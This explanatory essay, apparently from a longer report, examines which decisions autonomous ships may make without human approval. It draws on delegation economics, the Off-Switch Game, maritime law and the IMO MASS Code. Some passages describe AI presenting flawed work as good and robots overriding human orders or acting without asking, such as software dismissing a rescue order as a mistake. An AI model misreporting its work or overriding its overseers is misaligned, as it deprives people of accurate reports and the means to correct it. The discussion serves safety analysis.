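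The two software faults also show that a ship's onboard monitor should check whether the engine and rudder have done what the plan required, as well as whether the computer is running. On New Horizons, the fault protection reacted when the main computer stopped sending its regular signal. On Deep Space 1, most of Remote Agent still seemed to be working normally while its executive was stuck, and people noticed only because the engine stayed on. The monitor should also be able to switch off the decision-making software without a command from shore, because the link may be down.

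The spacecraft teams had far more time to prepare, and more staff per craft, than a ship's operator would. New Horizons' team began work on the flyby commands seven years ahead and built 20 versions of the main sequence. At the busiest point, the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff operated that one craft. A cargo ship meets new traffic every day, and its owner hopes that one person ashore can look after several ships.

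The surroundings were also much simpler. Dimorphos stayed in its orbit as DART approached, whereas another ship's crew may change course in response to an unmanned ship's movements. None of these craft had to work out what a stranger intended or whether someone needed rescue, so their success is weak evidence of how well software would make those decisions.

The owners of these craft could accept risks to their own equipment that a shipowner cannot impose on other people. NASA built DART to be destroyed, and Autosub3's team knowingly risked an expensive machine with nobody near it. New Horizons carried on after faults because missing Pluto was worse than endangering the probe. A cargo ship that kept to its timetable after its radar failed would be following the same rule, but it would also endanger the crew of a fishing boat ahead.

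## Deciding which decisions to delegate

Whoever commissions an unmanned ship has to go through its decisions one by one and settle which of them the ship may make alone. Four questions help:

1. How soon must someone decide? If a person ashore can't answer within the time budget, the vessel will in effect decide, whatever the company's rules say.
2. Can anyone undo the decision? A ship that slows down can speed up again, but a ship that has left a drifting boat 30 miles behind may never find it.
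3. Is the necessary information aboard or ashore? The vessel has its cameras and engine readings. People ashore have the owner's instructions and can telephone the coastguard. If the information is in the wrong place, the link has to carry it in time.
4. How far does the decision turn on values instead of facts? How close two ships will pass is a fact, and anyone can check it afterwards. No sensor can measure how much delay an owner should accept to spare a stranger some danger.

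The criteria for delegating a decision may conflict. A rescue can leave little time, which favours letting the vessel decide, but it can also depend heavily on values, which favours leaving the decision to a person. A simple model can compare the harm from delay with the other drawbacks, as long as someone can put rough numbers on them.

### The cost of old information

Suppose a decision comes down to one number, such as how many degrees to turn, and the harm from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the best choice. A 4-degree mistake is then four times as bad as a 2-degree one. Meanwhile the best choice drifts unpredictably as other ships move, with a variance of v per minute. A person ashore who decides on information t minutes old has an average cost of

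remote cost = vt + h

where h is the person's own average squared error. The onboard system has fresh information, so its cost is

onboard cost = m² + e

Here m is the objective mismatch, the gap between what the system aims at and what the people responsible want, and e is the system's average squared error in pursuing its aim. Delegation wins once

t > (m² + e − h) / v

Let v = 4, h = 2 and the loss from an onboard decision be 10. With information one minute old, the loss from a remote decision is 4 + 2 = 6, so the person should decide. At two minutes the losses are equal, and beyond that the vessel should decide. Captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey took an average of 2.9 minutes to understand an emergency, which would raise the remote loss to 13.6. If the vessel halves v by slowing down while it waits, the person has 4 minutes instead of 2.

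The onboard penalty of 10 could come from a mismatch of 3 degrees, which adds 9 when squared, and an error of 1, or from a mismatch of 1 degree and an error of 9. Better sensors that halve the error would reduce the penalty to 9.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. To reduce the mismatch, engineers have to change what the software aims at. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) similarly separates information from bias in organisations. An employee's decisions reflect both, and a manager can spend money to improve information or reduce bias, although training and internal controls only partly correct the bias.

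Engineers may find it hard to tell a mismatch from an error by looking at a ship's behaviour. A constant deviation to one side suggests a mismatch and random scatter suggests an error, but a badly calibrated compass also causes a constant deviation. People also have to agree on the right answer before they can measure any deviation from it.

The model leaves out several things that can change the result. If another ship is on a steady course, the operator can allow for its movement, so only the unpredictable part of the drift belongs in v. The best choice may stay within a limited range, so the loss from old information eventually stops growing. Squared loss describes collisions poorly, because a collision is far worse than a near miss a few metres wider. For irreversible decisions, a designer should therefore compare the chances of disaster as well as the average losses. Fresh information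 also helps the vessel only if it is correct.

The person's error, h, may depend on how long they study the situation. Suppose h is 8 after one minute, 4 after two and 2 after four, while their picture of the situation keeps ageing. The total error of a remote decision then never falls below about 11.3, so the vessel should decide even with a perfect link.

Delays vary too, so a vessel could wait a limited time for an answer and decide by itself if none comes. Suppose an answer takes one minute nine times out of ten and 21 minutes the tenth time. The average is 3 minutes, and under the formula the vessel should decide by itself. If it first waited up to two minutes for an answer, the loss would be 6 nine times out of ten and 10 the tenth time, an average of 6.4. The loss would be 10 if it never asked and an average of 14 if it always waited for the answer. These figures leave out any harm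 that occurs during the wait.

### An adviser with a different aim

The vessel could also send its information ashore and let a person decide. Economists have studied the same choice in firms, where a manager can delegate a decision to a better-informed employee or ask the employee for a report and then decide. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, describe it as a choice between losing control and losing information.

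Suppose a crewed ship is heading towards a storm. The right length of detour is equally likely to be anything from 0 (no detour) to 1 (the longest the ship could make). The captain knows the right length, but the owner ashore doesn't. The owner wants the right detour, while the captain, who will be aboard in the storm, wants one that is longer by b. For each of them, the loss from a detour is the squared difference between its length and the length they want.

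If the captain decides, every detour is too long by b, and the owner's loss is b². If the owner decides after a report, the captain has a reason to exaggerate, and the owner knows it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the captain's report then reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value.

For b = 0.1 there are two intervals, which meet at 0.3. The owner chooses the midpoint of the interval the captain reports, which is 0.15 for "short" and 0.65 for "long". If the true value is 0.3, the captain wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the captain does better by reporting "short", and above it by reporting "long", so the owner can believe either report. The owner's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031. If the owner lets the captain decide, the loss is only 0.1² = 0.010.

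For b = 0.3 the two intervals would have to meet below zero, so no report is credible. The owner can only choose the middle of the whole range, at an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. Delegating gives a slightly higher average loss of 0.090.

Dessein used this model to argue for delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). According to *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013), he showed that when all values are equally likely, the owner does better to delegate than to decide from a report whenever the report contains any information. This is because the reports are so vague that the owner loses more by relying on them than by giving up control.

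The owner can do better still by delegating with a limit. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof note that theory favours an upper limit on the agent's choice. In this example the best limit is 1 − b, and the table shows what it saves.

| Arrangement | Owner's average loss, b = 0.1 | Owner's average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Captain decides, up to a limit of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |
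| Owner decides on the captain's report | 0.031 | No credible report |
| Owner decides uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With the larger mismatch, delegation is the better choice only with the limit. Kolotilin and colleagues studied an arrangement in between, in which the owner rules out some options beforehand but still makes the final choice. For b = 0.3, an owner who keeps only detours of 0.34 and 0.66 has an average loss of about 0.058. The captain has less reason to exaggerate because the owner can no longer respond to a report by cutting the detour a little.

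The model's case for delegation weakens if the owner doesn't know the captain's bias or the captain doesn't know everything relevant. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that asking for advice can work better than delegation when the expert chooses what to learn, because an expert who has to persuade the decision-maker may gather information that is useful to both. People's reports can also be more informative than the simplest theoretical predictions allow, as workers' messages to managers were in Dominguez Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment. Workers and managers in that experiment wanted the same project in three situations and opposite ones in a fourth. Neither a dislike of lying nor gullible managers seemed to explain why the messages revealed more than predicted.

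As with a captain, letting ship software decide causes a loss equal to the square of the mismatch between its objective and the owner's. But a conventional collision-avoidance program reports the distance it measured, unaltered, even if the operator will respond by overruling it. The owner can therefore ask for the program's data and keep the decision without losing information to exaggeration, so Dessein's argument for delegation mostly doesn't apply. The case for delegating to such software has to rest on slow links, outages and busy operators.

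Strategic reporting could still return in other ways. A company that sells an autonomous system has a reason to design status reports that make the system look good. An AI trained on human ratings can also learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws if its raters see only part of what it does, according to research cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024).

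### A machine that gains by asking

Engineers choose the goals of a vessel's software, which they cannot do for a captain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine has no built-in conflict with its owner. Its goals can differ from the owner's because nobody can specify in advance what it should do in every situation. The paper asks whether a machine that allows for this possibility would let people stop it.

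In their game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the software on a survey ship proposes to abandon an inspection and return to port. It estimates a 70% chance that returning is worth +10 to the people responsible and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Dropping the idea is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the software asks first, a person who knows whether returning is worth +10 or −20 will approve it only in the first case. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting immediately, the better of the other two options.

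The gain from asking depends on how uncertain the software is. If it is 98% sure that returning is right, acting immediately is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8, a gain of only 0.4. If it is completely sure, the gain is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

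But people make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. For the software that is 70% sure, asking is now worth 4.4, and the gain falls from 6 to 3.4. For the software that is 98% sure, asking is worth only about 7.8, so it does better by acting without permission. It would gain from asking only if the person were wrong less than about 4% of the time. Asking an overloaded operator who approves every request provides no gain, even if the software is very uncertain.

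For a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve, the researchers derived a general formula:

gain from asking = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. s measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the true value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is negative in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of belief and human error.

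Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose poorly among its options, and the loss grows with the number of options. The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If each minute of delay reduces the payoff by 2, a three-minute wait cancels the whole gain of 6. During an outage, the ship can't ask anyone.

The scenario-based program that Johansen and colleagues designed uses fixed numbers for its penalties, so nothing in its calculation would lead it to request permission. A designer who wants it to wait for permission has to add a separate rule. Such a rule can still be sensible, because the designer may be unsure whether the penalties are right.

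### When the person errs or knows less

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that uses a series of orders to estimate what a person wants, then acts on that estimate even when the person ordered something else. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of the person is correct, the robot does better on average than one that always obeys. The worse the orders, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, although the robot learns more slowly from them.

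The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, a robot with this flaw obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more often and still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many considerations rather than too few.

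Suppose the software's model of the owner's wishes covers only fuel, delay and collision risk, and an operator orders the ship towards a drifting boat to attempt a rescue. The detour would worsen all three, so no sensible weighting of them would make it the best choice. The software would therefore treat the order as a mistake and continue on its route. Software that simply carries out operators' orders avoids this problem, but only while someone can send it an order.

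Milli and colleagues also propose a check on the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders are unexplained, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing considerations, without worsening those of other robots.

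A person who never makes a mistake may still lack information. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer.

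If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell from a request whether the code is old or new. The person then does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because mistakes with old code do little harm and the person can now infer from a request that the code is new.

The researchers proved that if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without loss. They found no simple rule for cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In another version of the example, the assistant should ask less often after the person learns more about the operating system, because together they can avoid the one disastrous combination without a question each time. A slightly larger set of possible messages can have the same effect.

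A vessel's sensors may detect the waves and any damage to the ship, while the operator knows the forecast and the state of the nearest port. A faster link doesn't necessarily mean that more decisions should be made ashore. How the operator interprets a request for a decision also matters. Garber and colleagues show that people can get worse results with more information if they ignore what they could infer from being asked. A request should therefore state why the software sent it.

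The proofs assume that asking the person takes no time or effort, that there is only one decision, and that the person is rational. None of these assumptions holds for a tired operator with several ships, so the results are more useful as warnings about simple rules than as instructions for dividing a ship's decisions between the operator and the AI.

### Three decisions

The table applies the four questions to a collision, a storm and a rescue.

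| Question | Avoiding a collision | Diverting for weather | Leaving the route for a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must someone decide? | Within seconds or minutes | Usually within hours | Often within minutes |
| Can anyone undo it? | An early turn, yes; a collision, no | Usually, while fuel and open ports remain | An approach, usually; leaving people behind, perhaps not |
| Where is the information? | Mostly aboard | Forecasts ashore, the ship's condition aboard | Pictures aboard, knowledge of other rescuers ashore |
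| Facts or values? | Mostly facts | Facts, plus a price on delay and damage | Largely values |

The case for onboard judgement is strongest in collision avoidance, because the best action changes quickly and the vessel has most of the information. The aim is also fairly clear, except when the software has to choose whose safety to risk, as in the encounter with the fishing boat. The software may have to make that choice itself if there is no time to consult a person, so people should set its priorities openly before the voyage.

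Whether to divert for weather is usually a decision for a person ashore. Suppose the human error and the onboard figure stay at 2 and 10, but the best choice drifts 200 times more slowly, so v = 0.02. The person then has 400 minutes, nearly seven hours, before the vessel would do better deciding alone. The software can prepare routes and recommend one, but it still needs authority to divert when the link fails for longer than those 400 minutes. The owner can give it usable priorities for this in advance, such as how many hours' delay to accept to avoid waves of a certain height.

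A rescue is easier to handle as a series of separate decisions. Slowing down, keeping the boat in distress in view and alerting people ashore are urgent but easy to reverse, so the vessel should do them without permission. They also give the operator more time to decide whether to go closer, which could injure people in the water, or stand by for a better-equipped ship. A person should make that harder choice if the communications link allows. If it doesn't, the vessel needs instructions that reflect the master's legal duty to help, and it shouldn't continue its voyage by default because nobody answered.

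### What a collision record leaves out

Suppose two ships each pass 10,000 other vessels without a dangerous approach. Their software is identical except that only one program gives weight to rescuing strangers. In ordinary traffic nobody needs rescue, so this difference never affects a manoeuvre and the ships build up the same record. An owner who studied only those records could not tell which ship would stop for a drifting boat.

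Both programs have a record of few errors in traffic, but this reliability is less help in a rescue. A program that reliably keeps 1,000 metres from small boats will also keep that distance from one whose crew is waving for help.

An agent's average error can hide a mismatch that grows in unusual situations. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives an example in which the agent aims at 1.5 times the right value plus 0.1. When the right value is 0, its choice is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. When the right value is 1, it is off by 0.6, a squared error of 0.36. An owner who knows this pattern can accept the agent's choices at low values and restrict them at high ones. But if the right value is 0 in 99 decisions out of 100 and 1 in the other, the average squared error is only 0.0135, and an owner who sees only that average might give the agent full authority.

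The check that Milli and colleagues propose could miss the same problem. In their simulations, every consideration affected every choice, so a missing one soon became apparent. But if a ship's first ten orders are all about traffic and timetables, a program with no term for strangers' lives can fit all ten. It would pass the check, and the omission might not show until the ship is ordered to turn back for the boat.

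## Who is in command and who answers

Long before anyone thought of giving software authority over a ship, courts had to decide how much authority a captain had when he could not reach the owners. Before the telegraph, a reply to a letter from a foreign port could take months. If the ship needed repairs or the cargo was rotting, the master, as the law calls the captain, had to act without waiting for the owners' instructions and explain his decision afterwards.

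### When the master could not ask

English law gave a ship's master a power called agency of necessity. An agent can make contracts that bind someone else, normally only with that person's prior agreement. In an emergency, the master could bind the owners of the ship and its cargo without their agreement if he had no practicable way to get their instructions, the action was necessary and he acted in good faith.

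In *The Gratitudine* (1801), a ship put into Lisbon in distress, and its master borrowed money for repairs, pledging both the ship and its cargo as security. The judge, Sir William Scott, upheld the pledge, although the cargo's owners had never agreed to it. In *Australasian Steam Navigation Company v Morse* (1872), a master had sold sea-damaged wool without asking its owners. The judges held that he had to ask only if he could expect an answer before the sale became necessary. The designer of an unmanned ship compares an operator's response time with the time budget in much the same way.

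The rule stayed the same as communications improved, but people could rely on it less often. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes from the Channel Islands, and the railway company sold them at Weymouth before they spoiled. The Court of Appeal made the company pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first. In *The Choko Star* (1990), a ship carrying soya beans ran aground in Argentina's Paraná river. Its master hired Greek salvors on behalf of both ship and cargo, and the cargo's owners complained that local tugs would have charged less. The Court of Appeal held that a master had no general authority to sign a salvage contract for the cargo. He could do so only under agency of necessity, which depended partly on whether he could reasonably have asked the cargo's owners first.

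Under Article 6(2) of the 1989 Salvage Convention, the master can sign a salvage contract for the shipowner, and either the master or the shipowner can sign for the cargo owners, even if the cargo owners could have been consulted. A container ship may carry goods for thousands of owners, and it could break up while a salvor checked which of them could be contacted. For other emergency measures, such as selling cargo, the master must still rely on agency of necessity, which generally requires that the owners could not be consulted in time.

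Owners who can be reached may also fail to answer. In *The Winson* (1981), salvors had taken wheat off a ship stranded on a reef in the South China Sea and paid to store it in Manila. The wheat's owner was in touch with them but gave no instructions, and the House of Lords held that the owner had to repay the storage costs. A vessel's software may likewise get no answer when it requests a decision from a busy operator, but it cannot act as anyone's agent in law, because only a person or a company can.

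In the past, the master was aboard the ship and out of touch with its owners. A master ashore in command of an unmanned ship can telephone the owners, the coastguard and a salvage company, and can sign a salvage contract under Article 6(2), but may have lost contact with the ship. If so, the master has the authority to act but doesn't know what condition the ship is in.

### The MASS Code's status and timetable

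IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is non-mandatory, so each flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides how far to apply it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable, so it might apply to a 24-metre survey vessel like Reach Remote 1. The Code excludes warships.

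Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory code starts in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider.

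Before then, governments and companies are supposed to try out the Code and report what they learn in an "experience-building phase". The committee agreed in May to set up this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how it should work. The committee left that to its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) announced in July, so the phase still had no agreed framework at the beginning of December 2026. The phase may also have little influence, because governments can adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

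### A human master, aboard or ashore

Under the Code, every ship should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre if no one is aboard the ship, but should be aboard if anyone else is.

This affects companies that want to move a crew ashore one job at a time, as in the plan that Krogness reported. Under the Code, the master could not leave while even one technician remained. Taken literally, the provision would also require the master of an unmanned ship to be aboard as soon as the ship rescued someone. The drafters can't have intended that, because in the chapter on rescue they expect survivors aboard to communicate with the centre ashore.

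Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. Before taking command, a new master should have enough time to learn the ship's situation and become familiar with both the ship and the centre. It should be possible to control the ship from only one place at a time, and displays at both ends should show which place that is.

Transfers of command could become far more frequent. The master of a crewed ship usually lives aboard for weeks or months, and officers can wake him, but a master ashore goes home after his shift. The Code provides for the master to receive alerts at all times, so the company must either send alerts to the master's home or transfer command at the end of each shift. With eight-hour shifts, a ten-day crossing would involve 29 transfers, and a mistake in any of them could leave the new master with a false idea of the situation.

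The Code allows only one master per ship at a time but doesn't limit the number of ships per master. According to a draft proposal from Britain and its co-sponsors, in a document published by the Council of the EU, an IMO working group had raised the possibility of one master being responsible for several vessels. The adopted text requires a separate staffing document for each ship and a watchkeeping plan for any centre that operates several. It also suggests that a flag state may need to review its approval when a centre adds a second ship. The flag state decides how many ships are too many, and experiments so far offer little guidance.

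### What the master should be able to do

The people responsible for the ship should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override them. Controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and not depend on that system. The people in charge should have "ample time" and enough information, and should always be ready to take over any autonomous function without putting its outcome at risk.

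That last provision is very demanding. On average, captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed longer to understand an emergency than an operator may have in the encounter with the fishing boat. A ship could comply in such waters if somebody ashore were already following every encounter closely, but one person could hardly do that for several ships.

The Code is much less specific about which decisions the master may leave to software. The master must approve the voyage plan and any change to it, but the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties. The Code therefore doesn't settle whether software may decide alone to leave a drifting boat behind, for example, although the master still has the duty to help people in distress.

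Ships and centres should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the voyage, including the software's decisions. Accident investigators can ask for these records, which may show whether the master had a real chance to intervene.

### Responsible without the means to act

The Code makes it easy to find out who is responsible. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz argues that this is not enough, because a company can appoint a master who lacks the information, time or means to do the job. He calls this a capability gap. The better-known worry is a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does.

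His argument starts from what a remote master depends on. Sensors determine what the ship can detect, and software filters what is reported. The connection has to deliver that information in time, and the screens have to make it clear. The company decides how many people are on duty and how they divide the work. A weakness in any of these can leave a master unable to command, even though the documents still name that person as master.

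Suppose an unmanned cargo ship passes the drifting boat from the first section. The master ashore has a working link and override, but the camera software misclassifies the boat as a buoy and sends no alert, so the master doesn't know there is anything to decide. In another version, the alert arrives while the only operator on duty is dealing with a fire on another ship, and nobody reads it until the boat is far behind. In a third, the master orders a rescue at once, but the ship has no equipment for lifting people from the water.

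The Code already calls for accurate information, ample time and clear lines of authority, so a company that leaves its master helpless arguably hasn't complied. Da Luz accepts that the Code begins to define the necessary conditions. But the Code doesn't quantify "ample" or "sufficient", so compliance depends largely on how strictly each flag state interprets them.

If masters are to answer for software's decisions, they need better means of checking them than they need for a trusted officer's. Masters have always been responsible for things they could not see, such as a mistake a junior officer makes while the master is asleep, and this could be a reason to hold them responsible for software too. But that officer is qualified, can call the master and can lose a licence for acting badly. Software can raise an alarm only for problems it is able to detect, and no court can discipline it.

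### What the law of the sea requires

Two articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea make the capability gap a legal problem for governments as well. Article 94 requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag, and to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of each one. Da Luz points out that the article does not require the master to command from the bridge. A master ashore can satisfy it, as long as the arrangement gives them real control.

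The flag state also has to supervise a workplace that may be in another country. Under the Code, a remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state or an organisation acting for it. A centre whose ships fly five flags would deal with five authorities, which might disagree about how much time is ample. Because the Code isn't mandatory, a state that ignores it doesn't automatically breach Article 94, but it would need another way to show that its control is effective.

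Under Article 98, each state must require the masters of its ships to assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, and to go as fast as possible to rescue people in distress when told they need help. A master need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and has to respond to a distant emergency only as far as can reasonably be expected.

An unmanned ship has no crew to endanger, so its master has fewer reasons to refuse to help people in distress than the master of a crewed ship. But its owner might argue that no one can reasonably expect much help from a ship without a crew. If states accepted that argument, owners could reduce their duty by building ships that cannot rescue anyone. The Code works against this, since each ship should have its own plan for assisting people, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay. Even a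 poorly equipped ship could call for help, stay close and shelter a small boat from the wind.

Both duties apply to the ship through a person, and it is unclear how they apply when only software has the relevant information. If a camera records people waving but no alert goes ashore, someone could argue either that the ship has found them or that nobody has. A flag state could avoid this dispute by requiring the ship to alert the master to every possible sighting of people in distress, but this would produce many false alerts.

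### Should a human always be in command?

Masters' associations and seafarers' unions want people to remain in command, and many of their members want those people to be aboard. In 2018, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations and the International Transport Workers' Federation sent IMO a survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, most of whom saw unmanned ships as a threat to safety at sea. Because the jobs of these organizations' members are at stake, the survey is better evidence of seafarers' fears than of the ships' safety.

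There are good practical arguments for keeping a master and crew aboard. People aboard can repair a pump or launch a boat, and a master can refuse an unsafe order. The international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, forbids owners to prevent a master from making a decision that is necessary for safety, and the MASS Code keeps this principle. A master who works in the owner's building, beside the managers responsible for the timetable, may find it harder to use that authority.

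Some governments share these concerns. Britain and its co-sponsors proposed another review of how the draft Code treated the people involved. At the committee's May meeting, the Cook Islands said the draft still gave these people too little attention. It also asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

Critics on the other side think that requiring a human master may prevent ships from ever being fully autonomous. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under the Code. At the May session, the committee also heard a warning against creating unintended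 barriers while the technology is still developing.

Friedman worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public. One of her reasons was that the draft seemed to require a minimum crew aboard, but the adopted text lets a flag state assign each position to someone aboard or to a remote operator. The contradiction is also smaller than it looks, because a program can decide without human intervention even though somebody has the power to intervene, much as an officer steers while the captain is free to take over.

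The conflict arises in practice when the link fails, because the master then cannot intervene. The Code allows for temporary disconnection, with a fallback state when necessary. However well its software performed, a ship designed to cross an ocean without any contact would be hard to reconcile with a master who is always responsible and ready to take over.

Other critics regard the human master as a formality, because a person who oversees thirty ships and approves every request technically meets the requirement to have a master but adds almost nothing to safety. This criticism is fair for close encounters that nobody ashore is already watching, but not for a diversion around a storm, where the master has time to make a real choice.

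Warships are outside the Code, so each navy's own rules determine who may decide to use force. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot. Some weapons may select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, although most of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft, for which an operator chooses the targets. A cargo ship's software may have more to decide when the link fails, but such a weapon must not select and attack new targets by itself.

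### Who pays, and who faces a court

The Code does not settle who pays for damage or who can face prosecution. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, lists liability for decisions made by software and the responsibilities of remote operators among the problems that IMO's earlier treaty review left open. IMO's Legal Committee has its own programme of work on autonomous ships.

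Liability for collisions generally depends on fault. Under a 1910 convention that many countries still apply, when both ships are at fault, they share liability for the damage in proportion to their faults. If nobody was at fault, or the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

Suppose an unmanned ship runs down a fishing boat because its camera software mistook the boat for glare on the water. The flag state had approved the system, the shipowner had maintained it and the master received no alert. The boat's owner might have to prove that the shipowner should not have relied on such cameras, or that the supplier tested them badly. That would require access to the software and experts who understand it. A court could more simply find that the ship failed to keep the proper lookout the COLREGs require of every vessel, and hold the shipowner liable whatever the reason.

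One state at the May session raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The owner would then pay for damage the ship caused without anyone having to prove fault, as tanker owners already do for most oil spills. The fishing boat's owner would not have to argue about software, and the shipowner could insure against the cost or try to recover it from the supplier. But an unmanned ship could face stricter liability than a crewed one even if it had fewer accidents, which would discourage owners from adopting a safer system.

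Friedman notes that the Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as something people cause, and asks whether a spill caused by software alone would count. The definition includes substances that people introduce indirectly, so a court could well decide, without treating the software as the polluter, that a company pollutes when a ship it sent to sea spills oil.

Under the Code, software should also be traceable to the companies that develop, supply or operate it. This helps an investigator identify whom to question but doesn't determine how much each company must pay. If the shipowner's contract with a supplier excludes claims for accidents, the owner may have to pay the whole cost of a programming error.

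After an accident, a master ashore could also face prosecution or lose a licence over a decision the software made in seconds. For collisions on the high seas, Article 97 of the Convention allows criminal proceedings only in the flag state or in the accused person's own country. If courts treat a master in an office as being in the service of the ship, Singapore might therefore be unable to prosecute a foreign master for a mistake he made there while commanding a Norwegian ship.

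Records could protect such a master by showing, for example, that the first alert came 20 seconds before the collision. But 30 days is a short time to keep them, because an injured party normally has two years to bring a claim under the 1910 convention. After a serious collision, the company will know at once that it must save the data, but a fisherman whose nets the ship destroyed at night may need two months to identify the ship. By then, a company that kept records only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence of what its software did and whether anyone ashore could have stopped it.

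## Setting the limits of the vessel's authority

The owner has to write down what the ship's software is allowed to do, in a form that engineers, operators and accident investigators can all use. The engineers need it to program the ship before the voyage, the operator needs it when the link to the ship starts to fail, and investigators need it when they read the ship's records after an accident.

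### The written grant

The blank forms that IMO attached to the MASS Code cover much of what a grant of authority should contain, although the Code doesn't provide for a single grant. For each phase of a voyage, the owner enters who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and where they are. Other tables list the limits on weather, area and operation, and the conditions for entering each fallback state. DNV described an imagined fleet of three unmanned short-sea cargo ships under similar headings, including mission, operating area, weather limits and communication link.

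Suppose a 90-metre unmanned ship carries containers across the North Sea in two days at 12 knots, with a master and operators ashore. The grant of authority to the ship could have five parts.

The first is the purpose of the voyage. The owner should rank the priorities as well as giving an instruction such as "Deliver the containers by 18:00 on Thursday", which doesn't specify when a delay is acceptable. The ranking might put people's lives first, then the sea and other ships, then the ship itself, its cargo and finally the timetable. Some of these priorities need numerical limits, such as a delay of up to 12 hours to avoid waves above 4 metres.

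The next step is to define the conditions in which the software may decide. The software must be able to check them, so "moderate traffic" is too vague to serve as a limit. The Code's guidance suggests a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The example ship might have authority in waves of up to 4 metres, with no more than eight other ships within six nautical miles and at least one working radar.

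The third part lists the actions the ship may take. It may change speed, move up to two miles to either side of its planned route, switch to one of two storm routes, anchor in certain waiting areas and call for help by radio. It may go further from the route only to avert immediate danger. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can think of every bad action in advance, but it also prevents the ship from taking a sensible action that nobody listed.

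People keep the remaining decisions, such as entering a port of refuge, accepting a tow or moving close to people in the water. For each of these, the grant of authority has to state what the ship does while it waits for an answer.

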